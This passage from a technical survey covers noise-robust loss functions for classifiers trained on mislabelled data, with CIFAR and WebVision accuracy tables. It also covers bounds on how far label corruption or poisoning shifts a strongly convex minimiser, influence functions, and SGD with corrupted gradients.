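| 0.01 | Start of training, 100 classes | 4% | 1% |
| 0.1 | Start of training, 10 classes | 20% | 10% |
| 0.9 | Well-fitted example | 93% | 90% |

The factor depends only on p, so at p = 0.01 a hard image with a correct label loses 96% of its influence, just as a mislabelled image does.

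The parameter q also determines how nearly symmetric the loss is. Summed over all k labels, the loss lies between (k − k^(1−q))/q and (k − 1)/q, or between 11.4 and 12.9 for ten classes and q = 0.7. From this range Zhang and Sabuncu derive a bound for symmetric noise. The minimiser on noisy labels has a clean risk at most

η(k^(1−q) − 1) / (q(k − 1 − ηk))

above the lowest attainable. At η = 0.4 this is 0.11, on a scale where one example's loss can reach 1.43.

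The fading pull delays memorisation of wrong labels but does not rule it out. The pull p^q(1 − p) increases with p until p = q/(1 + q), which is 0.41 at q = 0.7, so a wrong label pulls harder as its probability rises towards that value. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a larger q postponed overfitting, and with 20% noise and q = 0.8 the network did not overfit before training converged. Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a truncated version that removes the pull when p is below 0.5. Nearly every example starts below that threshold, so they trained on all the data for 40 epochs, or passes through the data, before dropping any. At 80% symmetric noise, truncation raised accuracy from 64.1% to 67.9%, compared with 53.8% for cross-entropy.

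### Underfitting when there are many classes

A new network gives each of k classes a probability of roughly 1/k. With 100 classes, the mean absolute error's gradient with respect to the correct class's logit therefore starts at about 1% of cross-entropy's. A larger step size does not easily fix this, because the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. It grows 25-fold between p = 0.01 and p = 0.5, so a step size that suits the start of training may be far too large later. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, Zhang and Sabuncu reached 39.9% accuracy after seven epochs with cross-entropy, but accuracy never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 epochs with the mean absolute error.

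Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023) showed in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning* that losses designed for 10 or 100 classes can fail almost completely at 1,000. At the start of training, a network's scores are roughly normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, however many classes there are. A bounded loss has a usable slope only within a certain range of scores, and this range moves upwards as classes are added until it hardly overlaps with the initial scores. On the 1,000-class version of WebVision, a collection of web images with many wrong labels, cross-entropy reached 62.6% accuracy, while generalised cross-entropy with its usual q reached only 13.3%.

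Lowering q to 0.48 solved the problem and raised accuracy to 64.9%. Staats and colleagues calculated that this value gives about the same initial pull with 1,000 classes as q = 0.7 does with 100. The table's formula gives nearly the same answer, since 0.001^0.48 and 0.01^0.7 are both about 0.04.

Their other remedy adds a constant to the score of the recorded label during training, so that its average probability starts at 0.15 regardless of the number of classes. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, this raised the accuracy of networks trained with mean absolute error from 6.8% to 76.5%, slightly above cross-entropy. With 40% noise, the same constant gave 44.2%, below cross-entropy's 46.5%, but half the constant gave 55.7%. The constant also raises the probability of wrong labels, so it restores their influence on training along with that of correct labels.

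*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) keeps the formula (1 − p^q)/q but replaces softmax with a different rule for turning scores into probabilities. The rule comes from minimising the worst expected loss over all distributions whose average features are close to those of the training data. The loss is convex in the network's final scores, though not in its parameters, so its gradient with respect to the scores cannot shrink as a label's fit worsens. It differs from cross-entropy on examples that the network already fits well, where its gradient is larger. With two classes, q near 0.71 and p = 0.9, the gradient is 0.35 instead of 0.1. In this respect the method resembles the unhinged loss.

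On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, the convex version reached 52.7% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for ordinary generalised cross-entropy and 42.3% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary version. Its predicted probabilities usually matched actual frequencies better than the ordinary version's, but on noisy CIFAR-100, cross-entropy was better calibrated than either.

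### Mixed, normalised and asymmetric losses

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers proposed several other ways to combine the robustness of the mean absolute error with the speed of cross-entropy. Symmetric cross-entropy, from 2019, adds the two together:

L = a log(1/p) + b(1 − p).

Symmetric cross-entropy does not meet the symmetry condition, despite its name. Its pull is (1 − p)(a + bp), which for a badly fitted label is about a times that of cross-entropy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, compared many such losses at the last epoch of training. With 40% symmetric noise, symmetric cross-entropy reached 79.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 58.1% for cross-entropy, but on CIFAR-100 both reached about 40%.

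Normalised losses, from 2020, divide a loss by its sum over all labels. Normalised cross-entropy is

L = log(1/p_y) / Σⱼ log(1/pⱼ).

Dividing any loss by its sum over all labels makes it symmetric, because the resulting values add up to 1. But the normalized loss can also fall because the denominator grows. With ten equally likely classes, normalized cross-entropy is 0.1. If the correct label's probability stays at 0.1 while one wrong class rises to almost 0.9 and the others drop to one in a million, the loss falls to 0.02, although the prediction is now confidently wrong. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a network trained with this loss on clean CIFAR-100 labels reached only 30.0% accuracy, against 70.9% with cross-entropy.

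Active-passive losses address this by adding a second symmetric loss. An active loss explicitly raises only the probability of the recorded label, while a passive loss also explicitly lowers at least one of the others. The usual combination is normalised cross-entropy (active) plus the mean absolute error (passive). These names describe the losses' formulas better than their behaviour, since the mean absolute error depends only on p_y, whereas the denominator of normalised cross-entropy involves every class. Still, the second term rewards a higher p_y directly, and the combination reached 68.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 labels. It has two weights to tune, and *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that even slight mistuning can badly reduce accuracy.

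Asymmetric losses, from 2021, relax the symmetry condition. Give each label a weight, with one label weighted more heavily than any other. A loss is asymmetric if the weighted sum of its values is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the heaviest label. If the weights are the label frequencies at an input and the correct label is the most frequent, the minimiser is the correct class with probability 1. One example is a variant of generalised cross-entropy with an extra parameter b:

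L = [(b + 1)^q − (b + p)^q]/q.

This guarantee covers instance-dependent noise, but it assumes that each input has a single correct class and that the model can choose its output freely at every input. Such a model also predicts the correct class when trained with cross-entropy, so the guarantee alone cannot explain why models trained with asymmetric losses are more accurate in experiments.

The 2025 joint asymmetric loss of Wang and colleagues combines normalised cross-entropy with an altered squared error:

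L = (1/k) Σⱼ (a·eⱼ − pⱼ)²,

where eⱼ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the rest. Expanding the square gives a² − 2a·p_y + Σⱼpⱼ², divided by k. Only the middle term depends on the label, and it has the same form as the mean absolute error, so a larger a gives the symmetric part more weight. For ten classes, the asymmetry condition requires a of at least 1.8 at 40% symmetric noise and at least 9 at 80%. Too large an a brings back underfitting, and the right choice depends on a noise rate that is usually unknown.

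In automated search, a program chooses the loss instead of a human designer. It tries many formulas, or many settings of a flexible formula, and keeps those that give the best validation accuracy. This takes many training runs, and a loss chosen on one kind of noise may not suit another. The fractional classification loss takes less computation because its parameter is adjusted during training. When there is little noise, the parameter first rises and then falls towards zero, where the loss behaves like cross-entropy.

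### Multi-class losses from one-variable functions

In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) reduce the design of a multi-class loss to choosing a function of one variable. They give two ways to turn this function into a loss for k classes, and derive conditions on its slope that make the loss symmetric or asymmetric.

Target separation starts from a decreasing function h and subtracts its values for the other classes:

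L = h(p_y) − a Σ_{i≠y} h(pᵢ).

If a = 1/(k − 1), the loss is symmetric for any h and matches the recipe of Lemire Paquin and colleagues up to scale. Other values of a can give an asymmetric loss. With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, any a between 0.098 and 0.25 gives one for every decreasing h. At a = 1/30, which is below that range, the loss is asymmetric only if the steepest slope of h is at most about three times the gentlest.

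Binary reduction compares the recorded label with each other class in turn and averages a two-class loss g over the k − 1 comparisons:

L = (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{i≠y} g(p_y/(p_y + pᵢ)).

The loss is symmetric if g(r) + g(1 − r) is constant. Hu and Ma use pairwise comparisons because a network that memorises a wrong label often also raises the probabilities of several unrelated classes, and the comparisons penalise this.

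The pairwise form also has an advantage at the start of training. With softmax, the ratio p_y/(p_y + pᵢ) equals 1/(1 + e^(−(s_y − sᵢ))), where s_y and sᵢ are the scores of the two classes. If g(r) = 1 − r, each comparison is the sigmoid loss applied to the difference between the two scores. In an untrained network these differences are near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. The gradient with respect to the label's score then has magnitude about 1/4 regardless of the number of classes k, compared with about 1/k under the loss 1 − p.

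This may explain part of the result of an experiment on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, where target separation alone trained poorly and an equal mixture of the two constructions did much better. Hu and Ma recommend two losses, both mixtures of this kind. They get each loss by choosing the slope of the curve, exponential for one and quadratic for the other, and integrating it.

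### Accuracy under random and human label noise

The table gives Hu and Ma's mean test accuracies (%) on CIFAR-100 over three runs. Every network is a 34-layer ResNet. The last column is for CIFAR-100N.

| Training loss | Clean | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% class-conditional | 60% instance-dependent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.4 | 40.0 | 7.8 | 41.8 | 24.7 | 49.7 |
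| Generalised cross-entropy (2018) | 64.6 | 57.5 | 20.8 | 41.9 | 41.8 | 51.6 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy (2019) | 70.6 | 38.8 | 7.9 | 41.6 | 22.7 | 48.5 |
| Active-passive (2020) | 68.0 | 58.1 | 25.6 | 42.1 | 41.3 | 55.1 |
| Normalised plus asymmetric (2021) | 69.0 | 59.5 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 42.9 | 55.7 |
| Joint asymmetric (2025) | 70.7 | 64.4 | 22.9 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 59.3 |
| One-variable, quadratic (2026) | 71.5 | 64.6 | 29.8 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 59.8 |

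The newest losses have almost closed the gap with cross-entropy on clean labels. They also help under heavy class-conditional noise, where older losses gained at most three points. The best gain over cross-entropy is about 10 points on human labels, compared with about 25 at 40% symmetric noise, so testing only with symmetric noise can inflate the apparent benefit.

CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. At 40% symmetric noise, the quadratic loss reached 87.6% and cross-entropy 58.1%. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, which uses human labels, they reached 81.8% and 61.8%.

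Recent losses with quite different formulas reach very similar accuracy on human labels. On CIFAR-100N, α-MAE reached 59.4%, within half a point of the last two rows of the table. The exact formula therefore probably matters less than having large enough gradients at the start of training and small gradients on wrong labels later.

The gains on large web collections vary more. Clothing1M contains about a million clothing images in 14 classes, and researchers usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet. Hu and Ma's exponential loss reached 70.0% on Clothing1M, compared with 68.0% for cross-entropy. On a 50-class subset of WebVision, the exponential loss reached 72.2% and cross-entropy 65.5%.

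### Selecting or correcting examples instead

Other methods deal with suspect examples directly. Selection methods drop them, and correction methods change their labels or model how the errors arose. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* also describes hybrids that discard the label but keep the image for semi-supervised training. Like robust losses, selection methods depend on early learning, because they treat examples that the network fits late as probable errors.

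The truncated version of generalised cross-entropy is both a robust loss and a selection method, because it drops examples below the threshold from training. Zhang and Sabuncu tested it on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, training a small network for 100 epochs and measuring accuracy at the last epoch, well after overfitting had begun. Generalised cross-entropy reached 64.8%, barely above the 62.4% that an earlier study had reported for cross-entropy, while the truncated version reached 79.1%. Removing examples held off memorisation for the full 100 epochs, which only reducing their influence had not done.

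Forward correction needs to know the noise. It uses a matrix T, where T_{iy} is the probability that an example of class i carries the label y, and trains with the loss log(1/Σᵢ T_{iy}pᵢ). In other words, the network predicts the true class, and the matrix converts this into a prediction of the recorded label. Zhang and Sabuncu compared it with their loss on CIFAR-100, in per cent:

| Method | 40% symmetric | 40% class-conditional |
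|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.2 | 42.7 |
| Forward correction, estimated matrix | 31.1 | 34.4 |
| Forward correction, true matrix | 54.7 | 70.8 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 61.8 | 47.2 |

In the second column, every wrong label came from the same neighbouring class. Using the true matrix to correct for this improved on cross-entropy by 28 points, while the robust loss gained fewer than five. Under symmetric noise, the robust loss did better than the true matrix. The estimated matrix did worse than no correction in both cases, and in practice usually only an estimate is available.

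These results date from 2018. The 2025 and 2026 papers on new losses mainly compare them with other losses, so they do not show whether a robust loss now matches the best hybrids. Hybrids often add data augmentation and semi-supervised training, which makes it hard to tell how much of their accuracy comes from handling the wrong labels. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out that hybrids' own settings are hard to tune because nobody knows in advance which labels are wrong, and it experiments with using a small set of corrected labels as a guide. A robust loss needs no such set, adds almost no computation to training, and can be combined with selection.

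### How much comes from stopping early and tuning

Much of the reported advantage of robust losses over cross-entropy disappears if training stops at the right time. The next table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with nominally 40% symmetric noise in four studies.

| Study | Network | Accuracy measured at | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sabuncu | ResNet-34 | Best validation epoch | 81.9 | 87.1 |
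| Bondugula and colleagues | ResNet-34 | Best validation epoch | 77.3 | 83.8 |
| Staats and colleagues | ResNet-32 | End of training | 65.7 | 86.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8-layer network | End of training | 58.1 | 82.2 |

The robust loss gains 5 to 7 points in the first two studies and 21 to 24 in the last two. The networks and training settings differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of stopping. But accuracy varies between studies by only 5 points with generalised cross-entropy and by 24 with cross-entropy, as one would expect if the robust loss helped mainly by protecting against training for too long.

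Stopping early does not require clean validation labels in the simplest case. Under symmetric noise, a classifier with clean accuracy A agrees with the noisy labels at an expected rate of

(1 − η)A + η(1 − A)/(k − 1),

which rises with A as long as η < (k − 1)/k. Apart from sampling error, the epoch with the best noisy validation accuracy is then also the best on clean data. Other kinds of noise give no such assurance. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) therefore reports accuracy at the epoch that noisy validation labels select, alongside the best epoch and the average of the last few. The latter two rely on the test set, so they do not show what a user could achieve in practice.

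Accuracy can fall late in training with robust losses too. In Hu and Ma's training curves for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100N, accuracy with generalised cross-entropy and with one of the 2021 asymmetric combinations rises quickly at first, then levels off or declines under several kinds of noise.

Tuning can change which loss performs best. On clean CIFAR-10 labels, a combination of normalised cross-entropy and an asymmetric loss scored 91.0% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 64.7% in those of Staats and colleagues, who used a different network and the settings from the loss's original publication. On the 50-class WebVision subset, generalised cross-entropy scored 4 points below cross-entropy in one study and 4 points above it in another. Hu and Ma improved their own losses by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 with 40% class-conditional noise by tuning the settings for that task, a gain as large as the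 gap between many published methods.

The training procedure affects accuracy even when the loss stays the same. In experiments by Lemire Paquin and colleagues, the change of step-size schedule that helped the unhinged loss raised the accuracy of generalised cross-entropy from 21.5% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise. They also tuned weight decay, the regulariser (λ/2)‖w‖², separately for each loss. Their cross-entropy baseline reached 69.7% on CIFAR-10 with an 8-layer network and 40% symmetric noise, compared with 58.1% for the same kind of network in the study by Wang and colleagues.

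## How strong convexity limits the shift of the minimiser

When a deep network trains on wrong labels, the damage depends on when training stops and how the step size decreases. A strongly convex objective has a single minimiser, and we can bound how far corrupted data moves it. The bound applies to both random noise and deliberate attacks, because the only thing about the corruption that matters is how much it changes the average gradient at one point.

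### The basic bound

Let F be the training objective on clean data, with minimiser w*, and let F̃ be the objective on corrupted data, with minimiser w̃. Suppose F̃ is strongly convex with constant μ. Its gradient then grows at least in proportion to the distance from w̃, so at the clean minimiser

‖∇F̃(w*)‖ ≥ μ‖w* − w̃‖.

The clean gradient is zero at w*, so the left-hand side is simply the change that the corruption makes to the gradient there. Dividing by μ gives

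‖w̃ − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇F̃(w*) − ∇F(w*)‖ / μ.

Corruption gives the objective a nonzero gradient at w*, so the minimiser moves to a point where the curvature has brought the gradient back to zero. For a given gradient at w*, stronger curvature makes this shift smaller.

Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved a version of this bound to protect privacy. To release a trained classifier without revealing any one person's data, they had to know how much that data could change the classifier. For a loss with slope at most 1, inputs of length at most 1 and the regulariser (λ/2)‖w‖², replacing one of n examples moves the minimiser by at most 2/(nλ). With 10,000 examples and λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.002. By the same reasoning, replacing a fraction ε of the examples, both inputs and labels, moves the minimiser by at most 2εX/λ, where X is the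 largest input length.

If the gradient of F̃ changes by at most L per unit of distance, the shift also has a lower bound, which is the gradient change divided by L. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) gives both the upper and lower bounds, which differ by a factor of L/μ.

### What a flipped label adds to the gradient

Flipping an example's label changes its gradient from ℓ′(z)yx to −ℓ′(−z)yx, where y is the original label and z is the original margin. The two gradients differ by a vector of length |ℓ′(z) + ℓ′(−z)| times the length of x. The table gives this length for an input of length 1.

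| Loss | Change at margin 0 | Change at margin 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 |
| Unhinged | 2 | 2 |
| Squared | 4 | 4 |
| Hinge | 2 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| Exponential | 2 | 54.6 |

For each of the first three losses, flipping a label changes the slope by the same amount at every margin. This is true even of the squared loss, whose slope grows without limit as an example is fitted worse. A flip replaces the slope −2(1 − z) with 2(1 + z), and the difference is always 4.

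Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, call such losses linear-odd. A loss is linear-odd if

ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z) = 2az

for some constant a, which is −1/2 for the logistic loss, −1 for the unhinged loss and −2 for the squared loss. The average loss of a linear model then splits into two parts:

(1/2n) Σᵢ [ℓ(w·xᵢ) + ℓ(−w·xᵢ)] + a w·m, with m = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

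The first part does not depend on the labels, which enter only through the vector m that Patrini and colleagues call the mean operator. Two datasets with the same inputs and the same m give the same minimiser, even if many individual labels differ.

Up to scale and shift, the unhinged loss is the only one that is both symmetric and linear-odd.

If an attacker flips a fraction ε of the labels, a linear-odd loss adds a fixed vector to the gradient, −2aε times the mean of yx over the flipped examples. The vector is the same at every w, and its length is at most 2|a|εX. For logistic loss with a regulariser, the basic bound becomes

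‖w̃ − w*‖ ≤ εX/λ.

This is half the bound for replacing whole examples. It holds whichever labels the attacker picks, provided that the attacker leaves the inputs alone.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Under symmetric noise at rate η, the expected value of m shrinks to (1 − 2η)m, so for logistic loss the expected gradient changes by η‖m‖. The vector m can be much shorter than X. If the vectors yx point in many directions and cancel, m is close to zero and random flips hardly move the minimiser.

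An attacker does not need m to be large. Suppose m = 0, every input has length X, and 10% of 10,000 labels are flipped. If the flips are random, the added vector typically has length X√(0.1/10,000), or about 0.003X. An attacker who can find 1,000 examples whose vectors yx all point the same way can add a vector of length 0.1X, about 30 times as long.

Theorem 10 of Patrini and colleagues concerns random flips, with rates ρ₊ and ρ₋ for the two classes. It compares the clean minimiser w* with the noisy minimiser w̃ among parameter vectors of length at most B. On the noisy risk, the gap between them satisfies

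R_η(w*) − R_η(w̃) ≤ 4|a|B max(ρ₊, ρ₋)‖m‖.

If the risk is also differentiable and strongly convex in the parameters with constant γ, the squared distance between the two minimisers is at most 2/γ times this gap. Logistic loss meets this condition only with a regulariser. The regulariser contains no labels, so adding it does not affect the rest of the argument.

The first inequality is correct when the two noise rates are equal, but not in general. Suppose every input is the number 1 and the two classes are equally common. Then m = 0, so the theorem implies that the minimiser does not move. But with ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, only 40% of the recorded labels are +1, and the minimiser of the logistic loss moves from 0 to −0.41. The error is in the last step of the proof, which takes the larger rate outside a sum in which the two classes can cancel. Stopping one step earlier gives a valid bound,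 with max(ρ₊, ρ₋)‖m‖ replaced by the length of the mean of yx with each example weighted by its noise rate.

Even when the theorem holds, it allows a non-zero shift, so it is consistent with Long and Servedio's four-point dataset, where ‖m‖ is about a quarter.

If the noise rates are known, m can be repaired. Patrini and colleagues replace each recorded label y in the formula for m by

(y − ρ₋ + ρ₊)/(1 − ρ₋ − ρ₊),

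whose expected value is the true label. They then run SGD with the corrected m. On eight small public datasets with 20% of the labels flipped in each class, the correction lowered the average test error only from 21% to 19%. With 20% of the negative and 40% of the positive labels flipped, it lowered the error from 31% to 22%. Equal rates only shorten m on average, whereas unequal rates can also turn it.

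### A one-dimensional example

Suppose every input is either +1 or −1 and the true label equals the input. The model has one parameter w and predicts the sign of wx, so every prediction is right as long as w is positive. With logistic loss and a fraction ε of labels flipped, the minimiser solves

1/(1 + e^w) = ε + λw.

The table gives the solutions for clean labels and for ε = 0.1. The last column is the probability that the model trained on clean labels assigns to the true class.

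| λ | Clean minimiser | With 10% flipped | Shift | Bound | Shift as share of clean minimiser | Probability of true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 1.99 | 1.37 | 10 | 41% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 1.24 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 24% | 84% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 20% | 51% |

The flips change the parameter in every row but never change a prediction. For any λ, w stays positive until half of the labels are wrong. The bound alone guarantees a positive w only while ε/λ is smaller than the clean minimiser, which means up to 16% flipped labels at λ = 0.1 and 40% at λ = 1.

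The squared-distance bound is tighter or looser depending on how one obtains the risk gap. At λ = 0.1 the actual gap is 0.020, which limits the shift to 0.63. Using the theorem's upper limit on the gap instead, with B just large enough to include both minimisers, gives a looser limit of 2.6.

A small shift in the parameters does not always mean a small change in accuracy, because the error rate can change quickly if many inputs lie near the decision boundary. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) requires strong convexity to ensure a unique minimiser and, separately, a Lipschitz condition on the error rate to ensure that models with similar parameters make similar numbers of errors.

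Suya and colleagues also found large differences between datasets when they attacked linear support vector machines by adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training set. Test error rose by less than 4 percentage points on two handwritten digit classification tasks, but by more than 30 points on the Enron spam dataset.

### What a large regulariser costs

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 in the example cuts the shift from 0.39 to 0.08, but it also lowers the probability of the true class from 84% to 60%, even with clean labels. This increase in λ hurts the fit more than flipping 10% of the labels at λ = 0.1, which lowers the probability only to 78%.

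Increasing λ also does not keep making predictions safer, because a prediction depends on the size of the shift relative to the clean minimiser rather than on its absolute size. When λ is large, all scores are near zero, where the logistic loss has slope −1/2, so the clean minimiser is approximately m/(2λ). The bound on the shift, εX/λ, shrinks at the same rate, so the ratio of the bound to the minimiser's norm approaches 2εX/‖m‖, which is 20% in the example.

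The choice of λ therefore depends on whether the aim is stable parameters or a low loss on clean data. Suppose some parameter vector u of length B fits the clean data well. The corrupted minimiser has a corrupted objective no higher than that of u, and for logistic loss it follows that

clean loss of w̃ ≤ clean loss of u + (λB + εX)²/(2λ).

The last term is smallest at λ = εX/B, where it equals 2εXB. This λ gives the best guarantee on the loss, but it bounds the parameter shift only by B, the full length of u, which is almost no guarantee on the parameters.

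### Curvature from the loss and from the regulariser

The bound εX/λ does not include the curvature of the logistic loss. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the loss's second derivative as 1/((1 + e^z)(1 + e^(−z))), which is at most 1/4 and approaches zero at large margins. In the example with λ = 0.1, the average curvature between the two minimisers is 0.255. The regulariser contributes 0.1 of this and the loss contributes the rest, so the actual shift is well below the bound.

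Curvature from the logistic loss is unreliable, though. Without a regulariser, the clean objective in the example has no minimiser, but flipping 10% of the labels gives it one at log 9, or about 2.20. The distance between the clean and corrupted solutions therefore has no finite bound.

The squared loss can make the objective strongly convex without a regulariser. Its Hessian is 2E[xxᵀ], so μ is twice the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ]. Flipping labels does not change μ, but μ can be very small if some direction is rare in the data.

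Suppose each input has two features with values ±1 that agree in 99% of the examples, and the true label always equals the first feature. Least squares on clean labels gives w = (1, 0). If an attacker flips the labels of the 1% of examples where the features disagree, every label equals the second feature and the solution becomes (0, 1), a shift of √2, or about 1.41. The basic bound allows exactly this shift, since the gradient changes by 0.057 and μ is only 0.04.

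Adding a regulariser with λ = 0.1 raises μ to 0.14 and cuts the parameter shift by more than two thirds, to 0.40. The clean solution becomes (0.63, 0.34) and the corrupted one (0.34, 0.63). On inputs where the features disagree, the clean model's score still has the right sign, but its size falls from 1 to 0.29. The corrupted model's score has the wrong sign on all of these inputs, just as it does without the regulariser, so the smaller shift doesn't prevent any of the errors.

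Curvature from the loss therefore does not worsen the fit, but it depends on the inputs. A regulariser adds λ to the curvature in every direction, including those that the data barely cover, but it pulls the solution towards zero.

### Real-valued labels and influence functions

The squared loss has a fixed limit on its response to a flipped label only when labels are +1 or −1. With such labels and bounded inputs, a regulariser also limits the size of each example's gradient at the minimiser. The objective at w = 0 is 1, so the minimiser has length at most √(2/λ), which limits the size of every margin. Neither limit applies when labels can be any real number, as in predicting prices. Changing one label from y to y′ changes that example's gradient by 2|y − y′| times the length of x, and an extreme enough y′ can move the minimiser any distance.

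Statisticians describe this sensitivity with the influence function. Move a small fraction ε of the data to a single point, find the new minimiser, and divide the shift by ε. The influence function is the limit as ε approaches zero. For a twice differentiable loss it equals

H⁻¹(ḡ − g),

where g is the loss gradient of the added point at w*, ḡ is the average loss gradient over the original data, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the objective. The formula resembles the basic bound, but it uses the actual curvature in each direction instead of the lower limit μ. It is also only an approximation for a real corruption, whereas the basic bound holds for any ε.

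In *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, Christmann and Steinwart (2007) used this formula to determine which losses are robust. They studied kernel methods, which fit a linear model to transformed inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, every transformed input has length 1, however extreme the original. They showed that when labels can take any real value and the loss depends only on the difference between label and prediction, the influence function is bounded if and only if the loss is Lipschitz. Squared loss is not Lipschitz, but a regression version of the logistic loss is.

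They also proved a bound for any contaminated fraction ε. For a convex Lipschitz loss with constant G, it is a constant times εG/λ, multiplied by the largest length of a transformed input. It covers losses with kinks, such as the ε-insensitive loss of support vector regression, which ignores errors below a small tolerance and grows linearly beyond it. (The ε in that name is the tolerance.)

In an illustration with 101 points scattered around the line y = x, Christmann and Steinwart moved one point to (−2, 100). At a prediction of −2 for that point, the derivative of the loss has magnitude 204 under squared loss and 1 under ε-insensitive loss. The curve fitted with squared loss changed much more than the one fitted with ε-insensitive loss. A few points at x = 100 still distorted a straight-line fit with a Lipschitz loss, because a linear model does not limit the length of the inputs.

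Many of these problems with extreme labels do not arise when the labels are +1 and −1. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) had earlier given conditions for bounded influence functions in classification, for methods including least squares, logistic regression and support vector machines.

### Why the bound does not carry over to deep networks

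A non-convex objective can have several minima, and a tiny change in the data can change which one is lowest. The function (w² − 1)² + 0.001w has its lowest point near −1. Changing the sign of the last term moves the lowest point to near +1, although the gradient changes by only 0.002 everywhere. SGD would not necessarily move from one minimum to the other, but where it ends then depends on its path, which the bound does not describe.

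Influence functions have the same difficulty, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) lists the assumptions that neural networks usually violate. The formula requires a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, but a network's loss often has zero or negative curvature in some directions, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum. The effect of removing one example also varies with the randomness of retraining, so even an exact calculation for one run may not describe another.

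A common fix is to add λI to the Hessian, as *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes. A large enough λ makes the matrix positive definite and therefore invertible. This changes the calculation but not the network's training objective. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, such fixes shift the result away from the effect of retraining without the example. *IMU* (2025) cites an empirical study in which influence estimates for deep networks often failed to predict that effect, although other researchers have defended their use.

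Influence estimates can still carry some information. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the examples that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact. These rankings may help someone search for suspect training data, but they don't provide a bound on how far the parameters can move.

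Weight decay adds a regulariser to a network's objective, but the values of λ used in practice are generally far too small to outweigh the downward curvature of the loss. Even for a linear model with logistic loss and inputs of length 1, a typical weight decay of 0.0005 would give a bound of 200 on the shift of the minimiser when 10% of the labels are flipped.

The bound does apply to the common practice of fixing a deep network's earlier layers and training only a final linear layer on the new labels. With logistic loss and a regulariser, that final layer is exactly the linear model of this section, and X is the length of the longest feature vector that the fixed layers produce. If the earlier layers also train on the corrupted labels, the features change and the guarantee no longer holds.

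## Stochastic gradient descent with corrupted gradients

The limit on the minimiser's shift describes where training on a fixed corrupted dataset would end if it ran to completion. SGD stops after a finite number of noisy steps, and an attacker who supplies data during training can change the corruption as the model changes. To follow training step by step, suppose that every gradient contains an error e of length at most B, so that the update becomes

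w ← w − α(∇F(w) + e).

The error in the gradient may come from wrong labels, altered inputs or faulty hardware. It can differ from step to step and depend on everything that has happened so far.

### Why the distance settles at B/μ

Let F be the clean objective, smooth with constant L and strongly convex with constant μ, and let w* be its minimiser. Take a step without any error first. The gradient is zero at w*, so if F is twice differentiable,

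∇F(w) = H(w − w*),

where H is the average Hessian along the line from w* to w. Its eigenvalues lie between μ and L. The step multiplies w − w* by the matrix I − αH, and if α is at most 1/L, the eigenvalues of this matrix lie between 0 and 1 − αμ. The distance to w* therefore shrinks at least by the factor 1 − αμ. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use the same contraction, which also holds for functions without second derivatives.

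An error of length B moves the parameters by at most a further αB, so

new distance ≤ (1 − αμ) × old distance + αB.

At a distance of B/μ the contraction removes αB, exactly as much as the error can add. Starting from distance d₀, the distance after t steps is at most

(1 − αμ)ᵗ d₀ + [1 − (1 − αμ)ᵗ] B/μ,

which approaches B/μ however far away training began. The table shows this limit for a model that starts at the clean minimiser, with α = 0.1 and B = 0.1.

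| Strong convexity μ | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | Floor B/μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 (merely convex) | 1.0 | 10 | 100 | none |

In the first 100 steps, curvature makes little difference because the errors have not yet accumulated. The step size affects how quickly the distance approaches the floor but not the floor's value.

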